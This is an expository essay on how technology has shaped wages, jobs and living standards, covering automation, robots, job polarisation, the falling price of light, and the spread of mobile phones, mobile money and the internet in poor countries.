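Firms and industries that adopted computers also hired more graduates, but for years it was unclear why. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) looked for the reason in the tasks that make up a job. They call a task *routine* if a machine can do it by following explicit rules, such as fitting a windscreen on an assembly line. Most adults can drive through city traffic, but that task wasn't routine because nobody could write down the rules. The table gives examples and the effect they expected computers to have.

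| Kind of task | Examples | Expected effect of computers |
|---|---|---|
| Routine manual | Repetitive assembly, sorting | Replace workers |
| Routine information work | Bookkeeping, calculation, bank counter service | Replace workers |
| Nonroutine analytical and interactive | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, managing people | Make workers more productive |
| Nonroutine manual | Cleaning, driving a truck | Little effect |

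Programs that learn from examples can now drive cars, so the boundary fits the computers of the late twentieth century better than today's.

Machines had replaced repetitive manual work since the first spinning mills, but replacing office work on this scale was new. New technology in the nineteenth century, and later the electrification of factories, had greatly increased the demand for clerks. Computers also created more information to handle, but they could process much of it automatically.

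Autor and colleagues expressed the idea in a simple model:

output = (routine labour + computers)^(1 − β) × (nonroutine labour)^β

Here β is the weight of nonroutine work in production. Computers and routine workers are interchangeable in the model, so an employer will not pay a worker more for a routine task than a computer would cost. Cheap computing also makes nonroutine work more productive, for example by letting a lawyer search every past case in minutes.

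Suppose the two kinds of work have equal weight and a unit of either initially pays $20. If the price of computing halves, pay falls to $10 for a unit of routine work and rises to $40 for a unit of nonroutine work. An analyst who does one nonroutine unit an hour now earns twice as much. A clerk who can do either one routine unit or 0.4 of a nonroutine unit an hour earns $10 an hour if she stays in routine work and $16 if she switches. Even if she switches, she earns a fifth less than before.

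To test the model, they combined official descriptions of what each job involves with census and survey data for 1960 to 1998. Routine work declined from the 1970s onwards, while analytical and interactive work grew. The change was concentrated in industries that computerised quickly, and there was little sign of this pattern in the 1960s, before most firms had computers. The change also occurred among workers at every level of education, so the growing number of graduates cannot be the main cause.

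By their estimate, these changes explain 60% of the shift in demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998. Counting job titles would miss almost half of that effect, because it came from changes within occupations, as when a secretary spends less time typing and more time organising.

### The graduate premium and the shrinking middle

Acemoglu and Autor (2011), in *Skills, Tasks and Technologies*, estimate that American college graduates earned about 48% more than high-school graduates around 1980 and 97% more in 2008. This skill premium depends on the supply of graduates as well as the demand for them. Goldin and Katz (2012) attribute the long growth in demand for skills largely to technology, and the growth in supply mainly to each generation's longer schooling. In its usual form, the relationship is:

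yearly change in graduates' relative pay = (growth in relative demand − growth in relative supply) ÷ σ

σ measures how easily employers can substitute one group for the other, and a common estimate is about 1.4. If demand grows by 4% a year and supply by 5%, graduates' relative pay falls by about 0.7% a year. If the growth in supply then slows to 2%, relative pay rises by about 1.4% a year, although demand is growing no faster than before. In the United States, the supply of graduates grew quickly in the 1970s and more slowly in the 1980s, so the premium could have risen sharply without any sudden change in technology.

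The task account also predicts fewer middle-paid jobs, because much routine work was in office and factory jobs that paid moderately well. Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, calculates that sales, office, production and machine-operating jobs fell from 60% of American employment in 1979 to 46% in 2012. Employment grew among high-paid managers and professionals and among low-paid carers, cleaners and kitchen staff. Deming (2015) dates this pattern from the 1990s.

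Goos, Manning and Salomons (2014), in *Explaining Job Polarization*, found that the share of jobs in middle-paid occupations also fell in all 16 western European countries they studied between 1993 and 2010. These countries had very different unions and minimum wages, so a shared technology is a more likely cause than any one country's policies.

Over a longer period, the professions gained most. According to Forked Lightning's *To predict the future of work with AI, study the past*, management, engineering, law, medicine and similar occupations grew from less than 15% of American jobs a century ago to 45%. Blue-collar jobs fell from around 40% in 1920–60 to about 20%.

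### How much automation explains

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022), in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality*, tried to measure how much of the change in American pay came from automation. They divided workers into 500 groups by sex, education, age, race and whether they were born in the country, and compared the change in each group's average pay between 1980 and 2016. For every group they estimated *task displacement*, roughly the share of its work that machines had taken over:

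task displacement = sum over industries of (share of the group's wages earned there × its concentration in routine jobs relative to the industry average × percentage fall in the industry's labour share due to automation)

They estimated the fall due to automation from each industry's use of robots, specialised machinery and software.

For example, suppose automation has cut labour's share by 20% in car-making and 2% in services. If men without a degree earn 40% of their wages in car-making, where they do 1.5 times the average amount of routine work, and the rest in services, where they do an average amount, their displacement is 0.4 × 1.5 × 20 + 0.6 × 1 × 2 = 13.2%. If graduates earn 10% of their wages in car-making, where they do half the average amount of routine work, and the rest in services, where they also do an average amount, their displacement is 0.1 × 0.5 × 20 + 0.9 × 1 × 2 = 2.8%.

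Across the 500 groups, a group's pay fell by roughly 16% relative to the others for every 10 percentage points of extra displacement. In the example, the men's pay would fall by about 17% relative to the graduates'. Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that automation accounts for 50 to 70% of the change in the wage structure. They estimate that automation lowered the real wages of men without a high-school diploma by 8.8%, and of women without one by 2.3%.

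Automation can have large effects on pay without making the economy much more productive. If a machine does work for $19 that a person did for $20, the employer saves only 5%, but the person still loses the job.

The 50 to 70% applies to differences between the groups' averages, not to the growth of inequality within groups, which includes much of the rise in the highest incomes. It may also include losses that automation didn't cause, because factory workers without degrees were also more exposed to imports and the decline of unions. The relationship held when Acemoglu and Restrepo controlled for several other possible causes, but that result depends on how well they measured each one.

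### Timing, trade and wage-setting

Card and DiNardo (2002), in *Skill-Biased Technological Change and Rising Wage Inequality*, objected that the rise in wage inequality did not match the spread of computers. Overall wage inequality rose mainly in the early 1980s, when few workers had a computer, and stabilised in the 1990s, when computing power was growing rapidly. They also pointed out that technology did not easily explain why women's pay was catching up with men's, or why the graduate premium rose much more among the young.

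The federal minimum wage fits the timing better. It stayed at $3.35 an hour from January 1981 until April 1990, and by 1989 inflation had cut what it could buy by more than a quarter. DiNardo, Fortin and Lemieux (1996), in *Labor Market Institutions and the Distribution of Wages*, attributed about a quarter of the growth in men's wage inequality between 1979 and 1988 to the fall in the minimum wage's real value, and somewhat more of the growth among women.

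Autor, Katz and Kearney (2008) answered the timing objection in *Trends in U.S. Wage Inequality*. In their data, the gap between low and middle earners stopped growing in the late 1980s, but the gap between middle and high earners continued to widen. An overall measure combines the two gaps, so it suggests that little changed in the 1990s. Their finding supports the task account for the upper half of the distribution, while the minimum wage still better explains the changes at the bottom in the 1980s.

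Unions and trade also affected wages and inequality. The share of American employees in a union fell from 20% in 1983 to about 10% in 2024, which weakened the bargaining power of many middle-paid workers. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) attributed about a quarter of the fall in manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese imports. These causes interact with technology. An employer with cheap robots or foreign suppliers can resist a union more easily, so assigning an exact percentage to each cause is somewhat artificial.

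### Low pay since 2020

After the pandemic, American employers struggled to fill low-paid jobs, and pay gaps narrowed quickly. Autor, Dube and McGrew (2023) found in *The Unexpected Compression* that faster wage growth among low earners reversed between a quarter and almost two-fifths of the post-1980 rise in the gap between high and low earners, depending on the version of the study. The pay advantage of college graduates also fell. Young workers without degrees changed jobs more often, which forced employers to compete for them.

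The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with links to trade unions, estimates that the real hourly pay of low-wage workers rose by 15.3% between 2019 and 2024. Employers kept buying computers and robots during those years, so a shortage of workers can temporarily outweigh the effect of these machines on low pay.

That advantage had disappeared by mid-2025. Pay was rising by about 3.7% a year for the lowest-paid quarter of workers and 4.7% for the highest-paid quarter, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's wage tracker. Pay growth for the lowest-paid quarter had peaked at about 7.5% in 2022. Low-paid workers' pay was still rising slightly faster than prices, but the gap between low and high pay was widening again.

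### Robots in American towns and in seventeen countries

An industrial robot is a programmable machine, usually a jointed arm, that welds, paints, lifts or assembles. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo studied how robots affected 722 local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007. They estimated each area's exposure from its mix of industries, since an area with many car workers was likely to get more robots than one with many hospital workers. American firms might also have bought robots in response to local booms or slumps, so the researchers used robot adoption in the same industries in Europe as an instrumental variable.

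One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of local people in work by 0.39 percentage points and local wages by 0.77%. Other areas gained from cheaper goods, so the estimated national losses were smaller, at 0.2 percentage points and 0.42%. The United States added about one robot per thousand workers over the period, so these national figures roughly estimate the total effect by 2007. Robots alone therefore explain little of the change in American pay. The much larger estimate for automation since 1980 includes software and other machinery and covers more years.

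Graetz and Michaels (2018), in *Robots at Work*, compared industries across 17 countries between 1993 and 2007 and reached a more favourable result. Robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, or roughly 5% over the fourteen years, and lowered the prices of the industries' products. They did not significantly reduce total employment, although low-skilled workers' share of it fell. An earlier version of the study also found that robots raised wages.

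One study compares local areas and the other compares industries, so they measure different things. If a car plant installs robots and lays off welders, nearby restaurants may lose customers and cut jobs too. The local comparison includes the restaurants' losses, while the industry comparison mostly misses them. The industry comparison also covers countries where employers had more reason to keep their workers.

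Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, found that new service jobs fully offset the manufacturing jobs that German areas lost to robots. Workers already in the factories often took on new tasks in the same plant, and their employment became more secure. Most of the loss fell on young people, who found fewer factory jobs open to them.

Studies of individual firms can easily make robots' effect on employment look better than it is. Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020) found in *Competing with Robots* that French manufacturers that bought robots tended to hire more people. But their competitors lost business and cut jobs, and employment in the industry as a whole fell.

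### Fewer injuries and more early deaths

Robots do much of the heavy and dangerous work in factories. *Industrial robots, workers' safety, and health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) found that a one-standard-deviation increase in an American area's exposure to robots reduced workplace injuries by about 1.2 a year per 100 workers. In Germany, a similar increase made work less physically demanding and reduced disability by 5%.

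*Death by Robots?* (O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani, 2022) compared American areas with different exposure to robots and tried to isolate the automation that local conditions had not caused. According to a summary by Penn LDI, the health-policy institute where two of the researchers work, automation between 1993 and 2007 raised death rates among men and women aged 45 to 54. Drug overdoses, suicide, homicide and heart disease all contributed to the increase.

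One more robot per thousand workers led to about eight extra deaths a year per 100,000 men in this age group and nearly four per 100,000 women. About 540 in every 100,000 American men of that age died in 2000, so the increase for men was roughly 1.5%. O'Brien and colleagues attribute 12% of the rise in overdose deaths among working-age adults to automation.

Gihleb and colleagues found that areas of the United States more exposed to robots had fewer workplace injuries but more deaths related to drugs and alcohol. Both findings can be true because injury rates cover only people who still have jobs, while death rates also include those who have lost them. In Germany, they found no significant harm to mental health. This fits the evidence that German factory workers usually kept their jobs, and suggests that losing work is more harmful than working beside a robot.

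American conditions probably made the losses deadlier. O'Brien and colleagues found that the effects varied with the generosity of state benefits, labour laws and the local supply of prescription opioids. Laid-off workers faced a danger that had little to do with robots if they lived in towns where doctors freely prescribed these addictive painkillers.

### Why the computer transition was slower

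Earlier technologies did not always favour the educated. When electricity reached rural Sweden, people with only primary schooling gained most. *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2024) compares the growth of American manufacturing after 1900 with the spread of information and communication technologies (ICT) after 1980. It measures each occupation's exposure to the new technology through the industries that employed its workers. Machinists and toolmakers were among the most exposed in 1900, and scientists, instructors and managers in 1980.

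| | Manufacturing, from 1900 | ICT, from 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Employment in exposed occupations | Grew quickly by 1920 | Grew faster than elsewhere only after 2000 |
| Relative pay | Rose little by 1930 | Rose quickly in the 1980s, faded after 2000 |
| Extra employment after 40 years, per standard deviation of exposure | About 20% | About 10% |
| Employment response of workers under 30 compared with older workers | 21% larger | 124% larger |

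The article gives the extra employment as 0.2% and 0.1%, but its equations use logarithms, so coefficients of about 0.2 and 0.1 mean roughly 20% and 10%.

After 1980, pay in occupations exposed to computers rose at least a decade before employment did. This suggests that employers wanted more of these workers and could not find them. If computers had merely spread slowly, pay and employment would both have risen slowly.

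Adão and colleagues think the reason was that older workers lacked the right skills. They measured the *task distance* between two occupations from the shares of manual, routine and cognitive work in each:

distance from A to B = sum over the three tasks of (share in A × log(share in A ÷ share in B))

Suppose a farm labourer's work is 70% manual, 20% routine and 10% cognitive, a factory hand's is 60%, 30% and 10%, and an analyst's is 10%, 20% and 70%. Measured by their mix of tasks, the distance from the labourer to the factory hand is about 0.03, and from the labourer to the analyst about 1.17. In the real data, the occupations that gained from manufacturing were much closer to the rest of the economy than those that gained from ICT. Among occupations exposed to ICT, the more distant ones had larger pay rises and smaller increases in employment.

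If older workers cannot change occupations, the workforce shifts only as young people replace those who retire. When 2.5% of workers retire each year and half of their replacements enter the new occupations, moving an eighth of the workforce takes ten years. Meanwhile, pay in those occupations stays high, which widens inequality but also gives young people a reason to train for them. In the researchers' model, the welfare loss from slow adjustment is a third smaller if workers respond strongly to pay (a 1% rise in relative pay increases the relative supply of labour by 3%) than if they do not respond at all.

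The evidence is weaker for the earlier period. The census did not record incomes before 1940, so the figures on pay compare manufacturing as a whole with other sectors. Nobody has comprehensive data on the tasks people did in 1900, so the researchers assumed that occupations ranked in much the same order as in recent decades. The difference between older and younger workers does not depend on that assumption. ICT-intensive occupations grew more among the young in all 17 rich countries the researchers examined.

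In Chicago Booth's *Which Workers Will Benefit from AI?*, Adão says the speed of the transition to artificial intelligence will depend on whether the technology complements skills that many people already have or skills that only a small group has. The researchers think it is too early to tell. Adão suggests that governments could support displaced workers with payments that shrink as younger workers replace them.

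### Telephone operators

The comparison between 1900 and 1980 includes only men. Women's work in the earlier period did not always adjust so smoothly, and telephone operators are one example. They connected calls by plugging cables into a switchboard, which was among the most common jobs for American women in the early 1900s.

Inventors had developed mechanical switching in the 1880s, but AT&T, which ran most of the telephone network, began to replace its operators only in the late 1910s. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, studied why the process took nearly a century. AT&T had organised much of its business around operators, who had once made up more than half of its workforce. It had to adapt both the machines and the business before they could work together. Automation became more worthwhile as the network grew, because the number of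 possible connections rises much faster than the number of subscribers, from 4,950 with 100 subscribers to nearly 50 million with 10,000.

Between 1920 and 1940 AT&T mechanised over half of the American telephone network, one city at a time. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares cities that had changed over with those that had not. Most operators' jobs disappeared, but young women who reached working age afterwards were as likely to have a job as before. Clerical jobs, also middle-skilled, replaced some of the lost work. Lower-skilled service jobs replaced the rest, and some of this work was in new occupations.

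The women who were already operators fared worse. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees to follow them between censuses, since many changed their names when they married. Ten years after the switch to machines, these women were more likely than operators in other cities to have a lower-paid occupation or no job. English bootmaking had shrunk gradually, but a telephone exchange could switch to machines overnight, leaving its operators no time to retire or retrain.

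## Cheaper goods and mobile phones

A new technology can benefit poor people as buyers even if it doesn't raise their wages, as cheaper grain did for landless families in Asia. The economists Joseph Schumpeter and Friedrich Hayek expected most new goods to reach poor buyers in time, and the evidence mostly supports them over the long run. But the wait has ranged from a few years to more than a century, and poor countries have often used new technologies much less than rich countries have, even after getting them.

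### Luxuries that become ordinary goods

Schumpeter wrote in 1942 that capitalism's typical achievement was to let factory girls buy silk stockings for less and less work, rather than to provide more of them for queens.

Hayek explained in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) why the rich get new goods first. At first, manufacturers can make a new good only in small numbers and at high cost. Rich buyers pay the high price and put up with the faults, while manufacturers use the income and experience to find cheaper methods. Poorer people can then buy a tested product at a lower price. Hayek thought that even a socialist government would have to let some people try new goods long before everyone else.

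One objection is that the wait itself does harm. If a washing machine saves 400 hours of work a year, a family that gets one thirty years after its rich neighbours spends 12,000 more hours on laundry than they do. When the new good is a medicine, some people die before they can get it.

Hayek could reply that without rich buyers the good would have come even later, or never. This reply is strongest when costs fall because manufacturers learn from early sales, and weaker when prices are high for other reasons. HIV treatment, for example, became affordable in poor countries largely because Indian companies began to compete with the original makers.

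### The price of light

Artificial light is the best-studied case of a luxury that became ordinary. In the 1990s the economist William Nordhaus burned firewood, lit a Roman oil lamp and measured their light with a meter to compare older sources with modern ones. His unit was the lumen-hour. A candle gives about 13 lumens, so burning it for an hour produces about 13 lumen-hours.

Tim Harford reports in the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* that in the eighteenth century, 60 hours of work could provide one tallow candle for 2 hours and 20 minutes every evening of the year. At 13 lumens per candle, that is 365 × 2⅓ × 13, or about 11,000 lumen-hours, so 1,000 lumen-hours took 5.4 hours of work. The last column of the table repeats this calculation for other sources, assuming that a modern bulb gives about 1,100 lumens.

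| Source of light | What 60 hours of work provided | Work per 1,000 lumen-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Wood fire | The light of a modern bulb for 54 minutes | 60 hours |
| Tallow candles, 18th century | One candle for 2 hours 20 minutes each evening for a year | 5.4 hours |
| Carbon-filament bulb, 1900 | 10 days of continuous bright light | 14 minutes |
| Tungsten bulb, 1920 | 5 months | 53 seconds |
| Electric bulb, 1990 | 10 years | 2.2 seconds |
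| Compact fluorescent bulb, early 1990s | 52 years | 0.4 seconds |

Ordinary price indexes missed most of this fall because they follow the prices of goods, such as candles and lamps, rather than the price of light. If a family pays 10 pence a night for candles that give 50 lumen-hours, then switches to an electric lamp that gives 500 lumen-hours for the same amount, the price of light falls by 90%. But when statisticians replace candles with electricity in the index, they normally link the two price series so that the switch itself does not change the index.

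*Introduction to "The Economics of New Goods"* (Bresnahan and Gordon, 1996) reports Nordhaus's finding that the money price of light fell to one three-hundredth of its original level between 1800 and 1992. Relative to an index based on the price of energy, it fell by 3.6% a year, which compounds to a factor of about 890 over 192 years (1.036¹⁹²). The energy-based index therefore roughly tripled (890 ÷ 300) while light became 99.7% cheaper. tutor2u's *Technology has improved living standards by more than we think* (2018) gives Nordhaus's own range for the index's error as a factor of 900 to 1,600.

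Cars, like mobile phones later, entered the official American price index long after they went on sale. After adjusting for quality and general inflation, their price fell by about 5% a year between 1906 and 1940. The index did not include them until 1935, when their price had already fallen by roughly three-quarters.

Nordhaus then estimated how much such errors might have distorted measured growth in American wages. Official figures show real wages rising 13-fold between 1800 and 1992. Allowing for improvements in other goods, he put the increase at 40-fold if the error was small and 190-fold if it was large. Official statistics would therefore have understated wage growth by about 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points a year.

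The economist Charles Hulten tested these estimates by working backwards from the average American's disposable income in 1991, about $17,200. Dividing by 13 gives an income in 1800 of about $1,300 a year in 1991 dollars. Dividing by 40 gives $430, and dividing by 190 gives $90, or 25 cents a day. Nobody could have lived on that, so the high estimate cannot literally describe incomes in 1800.

The calculation goes wrong partly because each extra hour of light is worth less than the one before. A family's first lamp let them read or sew after dark, but much of today's light shines in empty rooms. Fouquet and Pearson's *Seven centuries of energy services* estimates that lighting in Britain cost less than one three-thousandth as much in 2000 as in 1800, and that each person used 6,500 times more of it.

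The gain also depends on how much money a buyer has. Bresnahan and Gordon discuss a thought experiment in which someone with $1,000 can order from the 1893 or the 1993 Sears catalogue. They think most people would want to spend the first $200 or $300 at 1893 prices, on steak at 50 cents a pound or work trousers at $2.29, and the rest on modern inventions. By the same reasoning, someone with only $200 might choose 1893 for everything. New goods probably raise living standards less than the national average for people who spend most of their income on food.

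### New products for richer shoppers

More recent evidence from American shops suggests that innovation can also favour the rich for years. Jaravel (2019), in *The Unequal Gains from Product Innovations*, used purchases that about 50,000 households recorded by scanning barcodes. Between 2004 and 2015, prices for these goods rose 0.66 percentage points a year faster for the poorest fifth of households than for the richest fifth, a total gap of about 7.5%. Across everything households buy, including housing and services, the gap was 0.37 points a year, or about 4% in total.

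Jaravel argues that the gap arose because companies introduced more products for rich households as the number of those households and their share of income grew. The new products competed with existing ones, which lowered profit margins. Organic spinach, for example, cost 60% more than ordinary spinach in 2004 but only 7% more in 2015.

Low prices can increase sales, so Jaravel needed changes in demand that prices had not caused. He used population changes. If the number of older people grows, for example, demand rises for the products older people already buy. When population changes made demand for a product grow one percentage point faster, its price rose 0.42 percentage points a year more slowly. This effect accounts for more than half of the gap in inflation between rich and poor.

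Poor families can lose from price cuts on goods they do not buy. The US government uses an official index of food prices to adjust food stamps, the benefit that helps poor Americans buy groceries. Cheaper organic food lowered that index, so food stamps rose more slowly, although most recipients do not buy organic food.

These findings are consistent with Schumpeter's account, in which eleven years is a short time. Organic spinach is easier for a poor family to afford at a premium of 7% than it was at 60%. But many products never move from rich buyers to poor ones, because the two groups want different things. A single national price index also doesn't show that prices rose faster for the poor than for the rich. If the money incomes of both groups had grown equally after 2004, the real income of the poorest fifth would have fallen about 4% behind that of the richest fifth.

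### Earlier arrival, unequal use

Buyers in many poor countries had to wait for new technologies to arrive. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. It found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, and that newer technologies spread faster.

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended this work to 25 technologies in 139 countries. They separated the *adoption lag*, the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, from the *intensity of use*, how much a country uses the technology once it has it. A simplified version of their model is:

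log use = intensity + effect of income + time trend + b × log(years since invention − adoption lag)

Use of a technology grows quickly just after it arrives and then more slowly, so the shape of the curve shows roughly when it arrived. If two countries have curves of the same shape but one is permanently lower, that country uses the technology less intensively.

Average lags fell from 130 years for mechanical spindles to 49 for the telephone, 14 for the mobile phone and 6 for the internet. They fell fastest outside the West. For non-Western countries, the trend is:

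log lag = 4.37 − 0.0106 × (year of invention − 1820)

For a technology invented in 1973, this gives 4.37 − 1.62 = 2.75, or about 16 years. The table shows what Comin and Mestieri's trends imply for three invention dates. Their "Western" group also includes Japan.

| Year of invention | Lag in Western countries | Lag elsewhere | Intensity of use elsewhere, relative to the West |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55% |
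| 1900 | 20 years | 34 years | 37% |
| 1973 | 11 years | 16 years | 26% |

The difference in arrival times shrank from 42 years to less than 5, but the difference in use grew. Comin and Mestieri calculate that these two trends can explain about three-quarters of the growth in the income gap between Western and other countries from 1820 to 2000. Late arrival mattered most in the nineteenth century and low use in the twentieth.

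They do not try to explain why use diverged. Individual technologies vary widely around the trends, and only 65% of the country-technology pairs produced estimates precise and plausible enough to use. A technology can also reach a country long before it reaches poor households. On average, electricity reached countries 47 years after its starting date of 1882, or around 1929, but most rural Kenyans still had none in 2000.

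*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) is good evidence that mobile networks now reach poor countries quickly, but not that people there use them as much as people in advanced economies do. The paper reports that the gap in use has closed for recent networks, with developing countries' intensity of use at 110% of the advanced-economy level for second-generation (2G) networks, 98% for 3G and 135% for 4G. However, these figures count everyone who lives within reach of a signal, whether or not they use it. For technologies measured by actual use, average intensity in developing countries was 43% of the advanced-economy level for mobile phones and 44% for the internet.

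### Why the mobile phone spread quickly

The first handheld mobile phone on sale in the United States cost about $4,000 in the mid-1980s. Sub-Saharan Africa had about 2 mobile subscriptions per 100 people in 2000, more than 40 by 2010, and more than 80 by 2020. Landlines had never reached 2 per 100 people there. Subscriptions overstate the number of users, because many people have several SIM cards, but hardly any other complex technology has reached so many poor people so fast.

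One mobile phone mast can serve thousands of people, while landlines and electricity need a wire to every house. Phone companies sold prepaid airtime in very small amounts, so customers did not need a bank account or a good credit record. Families shared handsets or bought them second-hand, and people without electricity at home paid shopkeepers to charge their phones. A basic phone eventually cost perhaps $20, compared with about $400 for an ordinary power connection in rural Kenya.

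Rich countries had already paid to develop the phones and networks, which largely fits Hayek's argument. But governments also had to license competing companies, and buyers had to find the phone useful enough to spend scarce money on it.

### Fish prices in Kerala

Robert Jensen's *The Digital Provide* (2007) studied one such use, among sardine fishermen in the Indian state of Kerala. Sardines spoil within hours, and before mobile phones a fisherman at sea could not find out which beach market had buyers. Most boats returned to their home beach. One morning in January 1997, eleven fishermen in the town of Badagara found no buyers for their catch, while 27 buyers at markets within about 15 kilometres were about to leave without fish.

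Phone companies put up masts in three parts of the coast at different times between 1997 and 2000. Jensen surveyed 300 fishing boats every week and compared places that had coverage with places still waiting for it. Once fishermen could phone ahead, around a third of boats sold their catch away from home, and prices at different beaches became nearly equal. The share of the catch that fishermen threw away fell from 5 to 8% to almost nothing. Their profits rose by about 8%, and consumer prices fell by about 4%.

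Buyers and fishermen could both gain because less fish went to waste. A boat that used to dump 6 of every 100 kilograms now sells 6.4% more fish. Its income rises by 2% even if the price falls by 4% (1.064 × 0.96 = 1.02). Most of its costs stay the same, so its profit rises by a larger percentage. Boats without phones gained too, because they no longer landed their catch on beaches already full of fish.

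Mobile coverage arrived in stages, which makes this strong evidence for Kerala's sardine markets, but the findings may not apply widely. Janaki Srinivasan and Jenna Burrell later interviewed fishermen in Kerala and found that many owed money to particular traders, so they were not free to sell to the highest bidder. In a randomised trial in the Indian state of Maharashtra, Marcel Fafchamps and Bart Minten sent farmers free text messages with crop prices and found no significant effect on the prices the farmers received. Farmers can store many crops for days or weeks and learn prices in other ways, so a phone call is less useful to them than to fishermen, whose catch spoils quickly.

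### Mobile money in Kenya

In 2007 the Kenyan phone company Safaricom launched M-PESA, which lets people send money by text message. A customer hands cash to a local agent, usually a shopkeeper, and the receiver collects it from another agent. Before M-PESA, workers in the city often sent money home with a friend or a bus driver, which was slow and risky.

William Jack and Tavneet Suri first studied how shocks such as illness or a lost job affected families' spending. Households without M-PESA cut their spending by about 7%, while households with it did not have to cut back, largely because relatives and friends could send help.

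In *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money* (2016), Suri and Jack estimated the lasting effects of M-PESA, Kenya's mobile money service. They compared 2014 living standards in households that had gained many nearby M-PESA agents between 2008 and 2010 with those in households that had gained few. They concluded that M-PESA had lifted 194,000 households, about 2% of all Kenyan households, out of poverty and had helped 185,000 women move into business or retail as their main work. Households headed by women gained most.

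Milford Bateman, Maren Duvendack and Nicholas Loubere disputed these conclusions in 2019. They argued that Suri and Jack had ignored small businesses that failed, competitors who lost customers to the new traders, and people who fell into debt through loans on their phones. They also objected that much of Safaricom's profit went to foreign shareholders.

The point about competitors is only partly convincing. Suri and Jack surveyed households in general, so their local averages include many of the people who lost customers, but they could miss losses among competitors farther away. A more basic weakness is that agents chose where to open. Suri and Jack found no sign that places with more agents had already been growing faster, but agents may have foreseen growth that past data could not show. The earlier finding about shocks is more secure than the figure of 194,000 because it comes from comparing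 how families with and without M-PESA reacted to the same kind of event. A randomised experiment in rural Mozambique by Cátia Batista and Pedro Vicente also found that mobile money helped families through bad times.

### Fast internet and jobs

Phones and mobile money helped people mainly as buyers, sellers and relatives. In *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa* (2019), Jonas Hjort and Jonas Poulsen studied whether fast internet also brought jobs, using the arrival of undersea cables on African coasts around 2010. A new cable sped up connections mainly in places already on the land network, so they compared changes in employment there with changes in places farther from the network.

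Hjort and Poulsen studied 12 countries using three sets of surveys. The share of people in work rose by 3.1% in South Africa, and by 6.9% and 13.2% in the two other groups of countries. Most of the growth was in skilled occupations, but people with only primary schooling also gained. They found little sign that jobs had simply moved from unconnected places, and in some countries more new firms opened.

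David Roodman re-examined the study in 2024 and found that most of its results were fragile. Hjort and Poulsen counted a place as connected only if it was within about half a kilometre of the network, but the surveys recorded many locations only roughly, and an error of a few kilometres could put a village in the wrong group. The results largely disappeared when Roodman located the survey sites differently or changed the distance cutoff, which had no clear technical basis. The study can no longer support a confident claim that the cables created many jobs.

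Evidence from Nigeria avoids part of this difficulty, because mobile signals cover wide areas. Kalvin Bahia, Pau Castells and colleagues, in *The Welfare Effects of Mobile Broadband Internet*, combined coverage maps with repeated surveys of the same households between 2010 and 2016. The share of households in extreme poverty fell by about 4 percentage points after one year of coverage and about 7 points after two or more years, compared with households still without it. Rural households gained most, and more people found work, especially women.

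These effects are large for a service that many of the covered households did not use. Non-users may have benefited when neighbours with phones hired them or bought from them. But phone companies prefer to build where they expect incomes to grow. Tracking the same households over time removes lasting differences between places, but not differences in growth that began when coverage did.

### Who remains offline

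About 6 billion people used the internet in 2025, and 2.2 billion did not, according to the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for communications. In high-income countries 94% of people were online, compared with 23% in low-income countries. Worldwide, 85% of city dwellers and 58% of rural people used the internet, as did 77% of men and 71% of women.

Lack of coverage is no longer the main reason people are offline. The GSMA, the mobile industry's trade association, estimated in 2025 that only about 300 million people lived outside mobile internet coverage. Another 3.1 billion had coverage but did not use mobile internet on a device of their own. The GSMA's total is higher than the UN agency's because it counts people as offline if they only use a shared or borrowed device, or a fixed connection.

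Many people with a mobile signal lack the skills to use the internet, or find little online in their own language. Others cannot afford a phone that connects to the internet. The GSMA found that in low- and middle-income countries, the cheapest such phone cost about 16% of average monthly income, but 48% for the poorest fifth of people.
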